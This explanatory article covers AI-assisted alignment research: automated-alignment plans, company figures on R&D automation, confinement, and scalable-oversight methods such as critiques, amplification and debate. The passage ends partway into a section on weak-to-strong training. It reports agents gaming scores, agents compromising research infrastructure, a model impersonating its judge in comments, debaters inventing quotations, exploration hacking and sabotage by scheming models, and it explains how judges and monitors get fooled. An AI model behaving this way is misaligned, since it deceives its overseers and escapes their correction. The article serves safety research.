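# AI assistants for AI oversight and alignment research, and why they are confined

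## Why AI developers want AI help with alignment

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Most current methods depend on people to judge what a model produces, and developers train the model on those judgements. These methods become less reliable as models take on work that people cannot judge, so researchers in several programmes want AI systems to help. Some of these assistants point out errors in the work of other models. Research agents propose ideas, write code and run experiments over many steps with little human direction. Other researchers want AI to build formal models of the world in which people could prove that a plan is safe. All of these approaches use capable systems before anyone has established that those systems are safe, so developers also confine them.

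Suppose an AI model writes a million-line change to a company's payment software, and an engineer has to approve it. At 500 lines an hour, she would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read it once. The tests pass, but the model may have written some of them, and tests only catch the failures somebody thought of. She can ask the model to explain the change, but she can't check the explanation either. If she approves the change, she does so based on how it looks. If the model's developer then trains the next version on approvals like hers, the training rewards whatever looks right to an overloaded reviewer.

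Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) similarly warns that once models generate millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse, it could become very hard to tell whether the models are acting as intended. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge reliably without help. The obvious remedy is to give the engineer an assistant. A second model reads the million lines and lists twelve places where money could end up in the wrong account, which she can then read herself. This works if the second model is good enough to find the faults and honest enough to report them, so she now has to trust the assistant instead of the code. All these programmes rest on the hope that people can check the assistant more easily than the system it helps them check.

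### Each model helps to align the next

Nobody knows how to align a system far more capable than any person. The programmes share a plan that does not require this knowledge. People align a system of modest ability, whose work they can still read, and that system helps them align a slightly stronger one, which helps with the next.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, spell the plan out in order to criticise it. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They number the models Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on, and the plan then runs like this:

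1. A developer builds Agent 0, and people establish that it is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work alongside human researchers on alignment methods for Agent 1. Early on, people choose the targets while the agents write code, run experiments and search for bad behaviour.
3. The results go into an overall safety assessment: an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. A safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, is one form this can take.
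4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer puts Agent 1 to work, and its copies join the workforce that studies Agent 2.
5. The agents do a larger share of the research each time round. Once they outperform people at every relevant task, people hand over the main responsibility.

Round N therefore has to produce a calibrated probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given the evidence. Calibrated means that about 95% of the agents given a 95% chance of being safe really are safe. If Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research itself, the assessors also have to estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

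Bowkis and colleagues expect the role of people to change a good deal. Late in the process, agents would invent new research methods and measures and assemble more and more of the safety assessments, while people would decide where the resources go, much as a funding body does.

The scheme relies on Agent 0 being aligned and on each new agent being only slightly more capable than the last. A scheming Agent 0 could sabotage the research on Agent 1, and if Agent 1 is far more capable, Agent 0 and its human colleagues may not know how to align it. The risk of error also grows with each round. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are all right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a misaligned agent that slips through in round three will work on the assessment in round four.

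If the research fails to find a way to align the next agent, the developer will know it failed and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about the assessment being persuasive but wrong, even though no agent is scheming.

### From a blog post to company programmes

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, set out the idea in March 2022 in "A minimal viable product for alignment", a post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A minimal viable product is a start-up term for the most basic version of a product that is still useful. For alignment, Leike took this to be an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones.

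He argued that alignment teams had more ideas than researchers to pursue them, and that automation would let them turn computing power, and so money, into progress. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It would not have to be fully aligned either, since a model that offered some helpful ideas and withheld others would still be useful.

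The argument depends mostly on another claim, that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. Leike repeated this claim in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast. A researcher who could never have thought of the best of 100 proposals may still recognise it. If the claim is false for alignment research, people have no check on their assistants' work. Leike argued in 2022 that if people cannot recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they have the same problem with proposals from human colleagues, so doing the work by hand would not solve it. That is a fair reply, but it treats the two kinds of proposal as equally hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and does so more than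 the ordinary pressures on a human researcher do.

Leike also warned that AI help might speed up AI progress in general more than it speeds up alignment. Day to day, experimental alignment research looks much like other machine-learning research, so a system that can do one can probably do the other. Others disliked the whole approach. John Wentworth's "Godzilla Strategies" (June 2022), listed in *AI-Assisted Alignment*, GreaterWrong's index of forum posts about such plans, compared the idea to sending one monster out to fight another.

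OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. It promised the team 20% of its computing resources and gave it four years. The team was to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Leike told 80,000 Hours that he did not know how to align a vastly smarter system, but that aligning the next generation was substantially easier. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

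The plan continued after the team ended. Leike moved to Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved*, written after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, he restates the goal of a model that is as good as his colleagues at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He reported that Claude by then wrote almost all of the research code for his team there, did most of the reading of transcripts (records of what other models did in tests), and could run standard evaluations mostly on its own. Around that release, managers of Anthropic's alignment teams said in an informal poll that they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, so the tools were valuable but not yet a replacement for the teams.

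OpenAI now treats alignment as one use of a more general AI system. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the date for an automated AI researcher working under human supervision, and adds that such a system can also do safety or alignment research. Google DeepMind's safety researchers work on amplified oversight, in which AI systems help a person see the flaws in another system's answer. At the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must find ways to train agents for research that people are bad at judging, and they set out the open problems in doing so.

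### Tasks with a score and tasks that people misjudge

How far the plan can go depends on what kind of work alignment research is. A task is outcome-gradable if a computer can score its result, for example against hidden correct answers. Making a program run faster is outcome-gradable because a computer can time it. Bowkis and colleagues use a slightly broader term, "crisp", for tasks where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, such as proving a theorem.

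They call all other tasks "fuzzy", and many fuzzy tasks are harmless. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't explain how they know. Hard-to-supervise tasks are worse because they have no clear test of success and human judgement on them errs in systematic ways. The errors lean in the same direction, so averaging the judgements of ten reviewers does not remove them. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted without supporting evidence that light travels through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's measurements in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

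Research on making models more capable has comparatively few hard-to-supervise tasks. The researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but nobody can safely test this by giving it the chance. Researchers instead test the model's honesty, look for warning signs in its internal activity, or try a technique on a weaker model. They then have to decide what the result implies about the system they care about, and this is the step that is hard to supervise.

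Leike grants that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it spent a good part of 2025 on them. He doubts that this blocks the plan. He argues that researchers have already found ways to quantify several parts of the field, and that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. Bowkis and colleagues in effect reply that judgement can't be separated from the rest of the work and timed. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour seems to have a well-defined task, yet it has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to read an ambiguous response and what to report. Both descriptions can be accurate. A decision that takes an hour can determine how useful the rest of the week's work is, so the share of time spent on taste is weak evidence of how much depends on it.

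The experiments so far have used problems that are relatively easy to automate. For its 2026 trial of research agents, Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, which it describes as unusually well suited to automation. Some of the agents still tried to game the score.

### How much research the companies already delegate

The available figures come mostly from the companies themselves, and they cover AI research in general. None of them isolates alignment research.

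In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers.

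The 3.1 figure measures running time. An agent that spends eight hours on something a person would finish in one still counts as a full day, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise warns against reading the number as a count of researchers replaced. In OpenAI's data on results, over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to step in at least once. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still choose the research priorities. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, so these results too depend on a model's assessment of other models.

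Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, eleven days later. It rates research and development work on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It found no area at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

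Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, and there is no standard method for doing this. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Loose definitions alone can't explain a jump from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the exact level deserves little weight.

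Anthropic reports that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Raj relays Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time but little computing power. Even so, most of the delegated effort appears to go into making models more capable, the drawback that Leike foresaw in 2022.

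METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and attributes roughly 80% of the current gain to the use of AI in research. In informal Slack polls, some employees had put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous work has yet to contribute.

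Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. In addition, METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure, so it is poor evidence about the hard-to-supervise work that the alignment plan depends on.

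Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met this threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed this early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

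### What confinement covers

In 2022, Leike expected that an alignment assistant could be very helpful without access to the real world or the open internet. Such a system would be easy to confine. But agents in 2026 write and run code on their developers' own infrastructure, and in July OpenAI discovered that some of its agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

Confinement means all the measures that limit what an AI system can access and who can access it. Developers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting other systems, and monitor what the agents do. They also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and limit who may use the model and for what.

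These measures address escape, theft and misuse, each of which involves a different adversary. An AI system escapes when it acts on computers or networks outside the environment it was authorised to use, even if it only breaks into another machine to finish its task faster. In theft, someone copies the model's weights and can then run it on other hardware, without the developer's sandbox and monitors. Misuse requires neither escape nor theft, because a person with ordinary access can put a capable research agent to harmful work.

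A defence against one danger may do nothing about another. Even a perfect sandbox around a running agent will not stop an intruder from copying the weights out of storage. If the weights are well guarded, an employee with a login can still give the agent a harmful task. Good alignment is not a complete defence either. Leike observes in *Alignment is not solved* that simple training steps have been very effective at improving Claude's behaviour, and that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version just as smart and agentic.

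## Using AI to judge AI: critiques, task decomposition and debate

Developers train models largely by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a person or another model scores it, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. With enough training, the model learns to do whatever earns a high score, which can include tricking the scorer. Researchers call this reward hacking. Critiques, recursive reward modelling, iterated amplification and debate all use AI to make the scorer harder to fool. They differ in what the human judge sees and in what signal trains the model.

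### Critiques and decomposition

Critiques are the simplest method. One model writes the payment software, a second model lists faults in the code, and the engineer reads the list next to the code and checks what she can. Her score is used to train the first model. She can also train the critic by marking which of the faults it listed were real. OpenAI researchers tried this on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024. Critiques helped people find flaws in both, according to the history in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), although the critics also reported problems that did not exist. The 2022 study found that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. Critiques therefore keep working only while critics improve at least as fast as the answers get harder to criticise.

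A critique may be too hard to check. If the critic writes that two simultaneous refunds could pay a customer twice, the engineer may need a day to find out whether that is true. In 2018, Leike and colleagues, then at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling to deal with this problem. It builds on the reward model, which learns to predict human scores and then supplies the many scores that training needs. The developer picks out parts of the evaluation that people can judge unaided, such as writing a test that reproduces the double refund, and trains an assistant on each part with an ordinary reward model. The engineer then uses the assistants' reports to score whole changes to the software. Her scores train a new reward model, which is used to train the programming model. Once people trust the programming model, it can help them evaluate something larger, such as the design of a payment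 system.

Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues also proposed in 2018, splits up the question instead of the evaluation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes the basic step as Amp(M): a person answers a question with access to a model M. At first M can answer only simple questions, so the person breaks a hard question into, say, ten simpler ones, gives them to copies of M, and combines the replies. The developer then trains a new model to produce the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person works with the new model and can take on harder questions. Each model therefore learns to imitate Amp of the previous one, and is trained on answers to copy instead of scores.

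With ten sub-questions per round, the model's answer after three rounds stands in for a tree of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 simple questions. The person only ever sees one split and ten replies. This saves a lot of human time, but nobody looks at the whole tree, and an error in one round gets copied into the next.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model take turns defending opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who does not need to know the answer, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The winner's reward equals the loser's penalty. The hope is that defending a lie is harder than refuting one, so that training both copies to win also trains them to be honest.

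Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a debate about a large change to a program. With some invented details filled in, it could go like this:

1. Alice submits the change and claims that it works.
2. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong amount when a customer is owed 10.005 dollars.
3. Alice traces the function on that input, line by line, and arrives at the right amount.
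4. Bob accepts every line except one, a call to a library that rounds the number. He claims that it rounds down.
5. Alice cites the library's documentation, which states that it rounds up.
6. Bob replies that the documentation describes version 3 and that the company's servers run version 2.

The judge takes a minute to look up which version the servers run, then declares a winner without reading the rest of the code. If Bob is wrong, the code could still contain another bug. But Bob wanted to win and would have raised the most damaging objection he could find, so his failure is evidence that the rest of the code is sound too.

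Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, compare debate to the board game Go. The possible arguments and counterarguments form an enormous tree, and one debate follows a single path through it. One game of Go also follows a single path, but we can still learn something about which moves were good from a game between strong players. This inference depends on strong play, so a win for Alice means little if Bob is a poor reviewer.

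### What debate can decide in theory

Irving and his co-authors made the idea precise with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. They assume a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With a single helper who may be lying, the judge can settle questions that have a short checkable proof, a class called NP. With two opposed debaters who play optimally, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the result, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

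The extra power comes from the alternating turns. Write *a* for Alice's messages, *b* for Bob's, and *V* for the judge's verdict at the end. Alice's claim holds if

there is an *a₁* such that for every *b₁* there is an *a₂* such that for every *b₂* … *V* = "Alice is right".

Checking this directly would require going through every possible exchange. The judge instead checks one exchange and relies on Alice and Bob to have chosen their best moves. According to Buhl and colleagues, the class grows to NEXP if the judge can also cross-examine the debaters, which lets her catch a player who gives inconsistent answers. NEXP includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long even to check.

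*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the minimum number of bits of a debate transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and concludes that even complex tasks need very little human judgement.

These results make the strong assumptions that the judge is right about the last step, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, which no real model does. If the debaters are limited, a dishonest one can exploit errors that are easy to hide and hard to find.

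### Hiding an error in a long argument

Alice and Bob are debating whether N, a 600-digit product of two large primes, is itself prime. A computer can quickly establish that it isn't, but nobody knows a practical way to find the two factors. Alice dishonestly claims that N is prime. To support this, she divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Her reasoning is valid, since N would be prime if all 1,000 subclaims were true. Bob knows that one of them is false. The rules require him to choose one subclaim to attack, but he doesn't know which range holds the factor, so he almost certainly attacks a true one and loses. Alice can make this argument without knowing where the factor is either.

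The obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, arises when a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into sub-questions so hard that neither side can find the flaw in the argument. The judge can't just side with the opponent who insists that there is an error somewhere, because the opponent could say the same about any long argument that is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

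An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by having Alice write out the full argument in a form that people could judge, instead of narrowing the dispute. For a software change, she would have to write documentation that already answers every plausible objection, which would remove much of the saving in effort.

Prover-estimator debate still narrows the dispute to one subclaim at a time, but it changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither player can locate an error, Bob wins.

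In the case of N, Bob can now give every subclaim a probability of 99.9%, because he knows that one of the 1,000 is false. Alice has to show that one particular probability is wrong, which she can't do reliably because she would have to know roughly where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth, using not much more computing effort than she does. An honest Bob therefore wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even when her argument is obfuscated.

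The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If N is prime and Alice is honest, all 1,000 subclaims are true, but Bob can still assign each a probability of 99.9%, and that error is too small for Alice to exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not have large effects on the conclusion. Alice needs only one stable argument, so for a prime number she could try a short mathematical certificate instead of the 1,000 ranges. Some problems have no efficient stable argument, and for those the protocol rejects true claims, which makes it less useful but does not lead it to accept false ones.

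An early version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and fixed. The mistaken version defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the July 2026 version uses changes in each subclaim's own probability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a further protocol. Buhl and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate does not penalize a prover who uses a word in different senses in different subclaims. Cross-examination catches this, but nobody has yet combined the two methods in a single protocol with the desired properties.

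### Do debates help the judge?

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates about the content of a story did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than a baseline called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask questions. In those studies the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and the advantage shrank when the judge could see it too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting useful passages, which does little to help an engineer who can already see all the code.

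Human judges have since done better on questions outside their expertise. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each pair over three turns, and chose judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. The five experiments had 507 participants. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but changed little with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

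The direction of the effect is encouraging, but random guessing would score 50% on these questions. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it finished only about nine points ahead. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions the judges had not seen debated, where scores rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily produce a rise of that size.

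Debaters can also exploit human weaknesses. In 196 of the debates judged in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater used an argument built on a known human bias, and judges sided with that debater 121 times (62%). Judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, but the samples compared were small.

AI judges matter because human judges are too slow to score every training example. Carro and colleagues found that debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. For most of the weaker models, they found no gain comparable to the one in people.

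Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such splits. In their experiments, a strong model solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairs of strong and weak models on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from judges no longer approving wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

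Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. With only five pairs, this pattern is plausible rather than established, but a developer can test for it before relying on a critic. Elasky and colleagues also found that later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. One independent critique produced almost all of the gain, so debate in their experiment was hardly better than the simplest method.

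Weak judges may do better if the advisers cooperate rather than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest judge but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones, which seem able to learn from the conflict.

### Training a model through debate

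A judge that is reliable on ordinary answers may fail once a model has learned to fool it over thousands of training steps. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the scores. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge did not change during training and could solve only about 67% of the problems itself. The researchers kept the correct answers out of the training and used them only to monitor the results.

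In the ordinary version, Alice writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether her answer is correct. If six votes favour her, she gets a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, Bob writes a critique before the judge votes, and his reward is one minus Alice's, or 0.25 in this example. The same model plays both Alice and Bob.

Without Bob, Alice's rewards went up while her accuracy went down. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training she did so about 90% of the time. The judge's own responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob in the game, the judge stayed about as accurate as before, and Alice's accuracy did not fall after peaking at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap,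 or about 45%.

Two percentage points is not much. Kenton and colleagues think the lasting accuracy matters more, and this seems right, because on tasks without an answer key a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the peak.

In early runs of the same experiments, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words, which also keeps him from explaining a subtle error properly. They consider judge hacking the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. A rebuttal from Alice then helped the judge, though it had made no difference with the normal judge. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that further rounds add little, but suggests that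 very weak judges are an exception.

Another of their tests bears on the hope that truth is easier to defend. They rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side it favoured, and he learned this only slowly. When they trained him to classify solutions himself, he learned to do it accurately, so he could recognise the truth but had trouble convincing the judge of it. Nobody has yet shown that debate training works for the open-ended judgements that make alignment research hard, and Kenton and colleagues call this the most critical open question.

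### How the capability gap affects oversight

In all of these experiments the judge was only somewhat weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the gap widens. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it, and rate both sides with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. The chance that the overseer wins is

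*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₘ − *E*ₒ)/400)),

where *E*ₘ is the score of the model under oversight and *E*ₒ that of the overseer. Equal scores give 50%. If the model is 200 points ahead, the overseer wins 24% of the time, and at 400 points about 9%.

These scores measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues then ask how that skill depends on general capability, which they measure with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. They propose that a model can't play the game at all below some level of capability, that its skill then rises linearly with capability, and that it eventually levels off. The slope can differ between the two sides, and this largely determines whether oversight keeps working as models improve.

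They measured the slopes in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest in which one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, at least on the main set of questions. In the hidden-flaw game, extra capability helped the model hiding the flaw more than the model looking for it, mostly because the hider more often managed to write a flaw that worked.

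Engels and colleagues also model nested scalable oversight, a plan in which each model oversees the next. Suppose the final model is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general capability and 400 points better at the oversight game, and that each side's skill at the game rises point for point with its general capability. If the first overseer oversees the final model directly, it succeeds 9% of the time. If there are instead five steps of 200 points in general capability, each overseer is 400 points better at the game than the model it watches and succeeds 91% of the time. The chance that all five steps succeed is 0.91⁵, or about 62%.

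Splitting the capability gap into steps helps here because the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally capable. If it favours the other side, extra steps only add chances to fail, so a single step is best. Even in this favourable case, oversight has a 38% chance of failing, which is too high for a dangerous system.

For a gap of 400 points in general capability, the estimated success rates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws and 9.4% for the escape game. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a debate judge who guesses is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% is therefore barely better than guessing. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, and they acted deceptively only because their prompts told them to. The percentages are probably a poor guide to current systems, but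 the formula is still useful for seeing which quantities matter.

### Two plans that rely on these methods

Amplified oversight is central to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The goal is to judge an AI system's output as well as someone could if they understood all of the system's reasons for it and had unlimited time to reflect. The paper uses the example of a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. The AI systems themselves help to bring out the reasons, and people break a question that is too hard into ones they can supervise. The resulting judgement then becomes the training signal.

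The plan still works only if the assistants bring out the real reasons, including any that would count against them. People must also be able to supervise the reduced questions, which the plan calls a hypothesis. Training on a good signal must then produce a system that also behaves well in new situations, which the plan treats as a further task. The debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, from the same company, supports one part of this on mathematics problems.

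The UK AI Security Institute's sketch by Buhl and colleagues is more specific. It sets out the argument a developer would have to make to show that a slightly superhuman research agent, trained through debate, will not sabotage research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, it works for perhaps twelve hours, it returns something like a research paper, and they reset the data centre. A separate copy of the model discusses ideas with the developers but cannot run code. The argument has four claims:

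1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training while the agent is in use keeps the error rate low.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to unacceptable harm.

The fourth claim rests on arithmetic. If a run has 500 actions and at most 1% are bad, the developer should expect no more than five bad actions. If successful sabotage takes twenty, the agent is unlikely to manage it in one run. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from spreading the sabotage over several runs.

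Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could make this argument convincingly yet. The first claim fails if a model does exploration hacking, avoiding certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. For instance, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The sketch therefore needs a guarantee that the model has left no high-reward strategies untried, and no one knows how to provide one.

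The second claim depends on a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate may be one, but it is useful only for questions with stable arguments. The claim also depends on human judges who make no large systematic errors. And it assumes that step-by-step argument is a good way to reach the truth, which is doubtful for research taste, since a good researcher often can't explain why one project looks more promising than another. The third and fourth claims hold only where a few mistakes do little damage, so they don't apply to an agent that could cause a catastrophe with one action.

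*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to how AI researchers use safety cases in general. In industries where failures kill people, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases mostly try to justify a system that developers have already built. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is partly open to this criticism because they begin with a conclusion and look for evidence to support it. But they also tie the argument to how developers train the agent, and their main result is a list of research problems to solve beforehand.

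### When the smaller questions are also hard

Bowkis and colleagues raise an objection that applies to all of these methods. Breaking a question down is meant to produce questions a person can judge correctly, such as the version of a library, but in alignment research it may produce another question that is hard to supervise, such as how well the results of an experiment on one specially built model apply to the next agent. A wrong answer can invalidate any safety assessment that cites the experiment. Combining many uncertain and related answers is also difficult.

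Bowkis and colleagues also reply that decomposition is useful as long as each sub-question is easier to judge correctly than the original question, even if people judge the sub-questions imperfectly.

How much easier the sub-questions must be than the original question depends on the method. Suppose that people get the original question right 60% of the time and each of ten sub-questions right 95% of the time. If the conclusion needs all ten answers to be right and errors are independent, people will still reach it correctly only about 60% of the time. A method that combines many judgements, such as amplification, may therefore gain nothing even if each sub-question is easier than the original. In debate, the judge rules on only one sub-question, so errors do not compound. But the debaters choose which one, and a dishonest debater will steer towards the question that people are most likely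 to get wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues leave open to what extent the sub-questions of alignment research are easier. They suggest testing this on tasks that only experts can judge, by measuring how much closer each method brings non-experts' verdicts to those of the experts.

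## Agents that search for ways to train a strong model with weak supervision

Critiques, task decomposition and debate are all meant to improve the judgements that a model trains on. In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers accept flawed judgements and look for a way to train on them that still produces a model better than its supervisor. They can study this before superhuman systems exist by using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the superhuman system. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of AI agents had come close to the maximum score on one version of the problem. It then tried one of the agents' methods on one of its production models, and the method made no measurable difference.

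### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment as members of OpenAI's Superalignment team. With some invented scores, it works like this:
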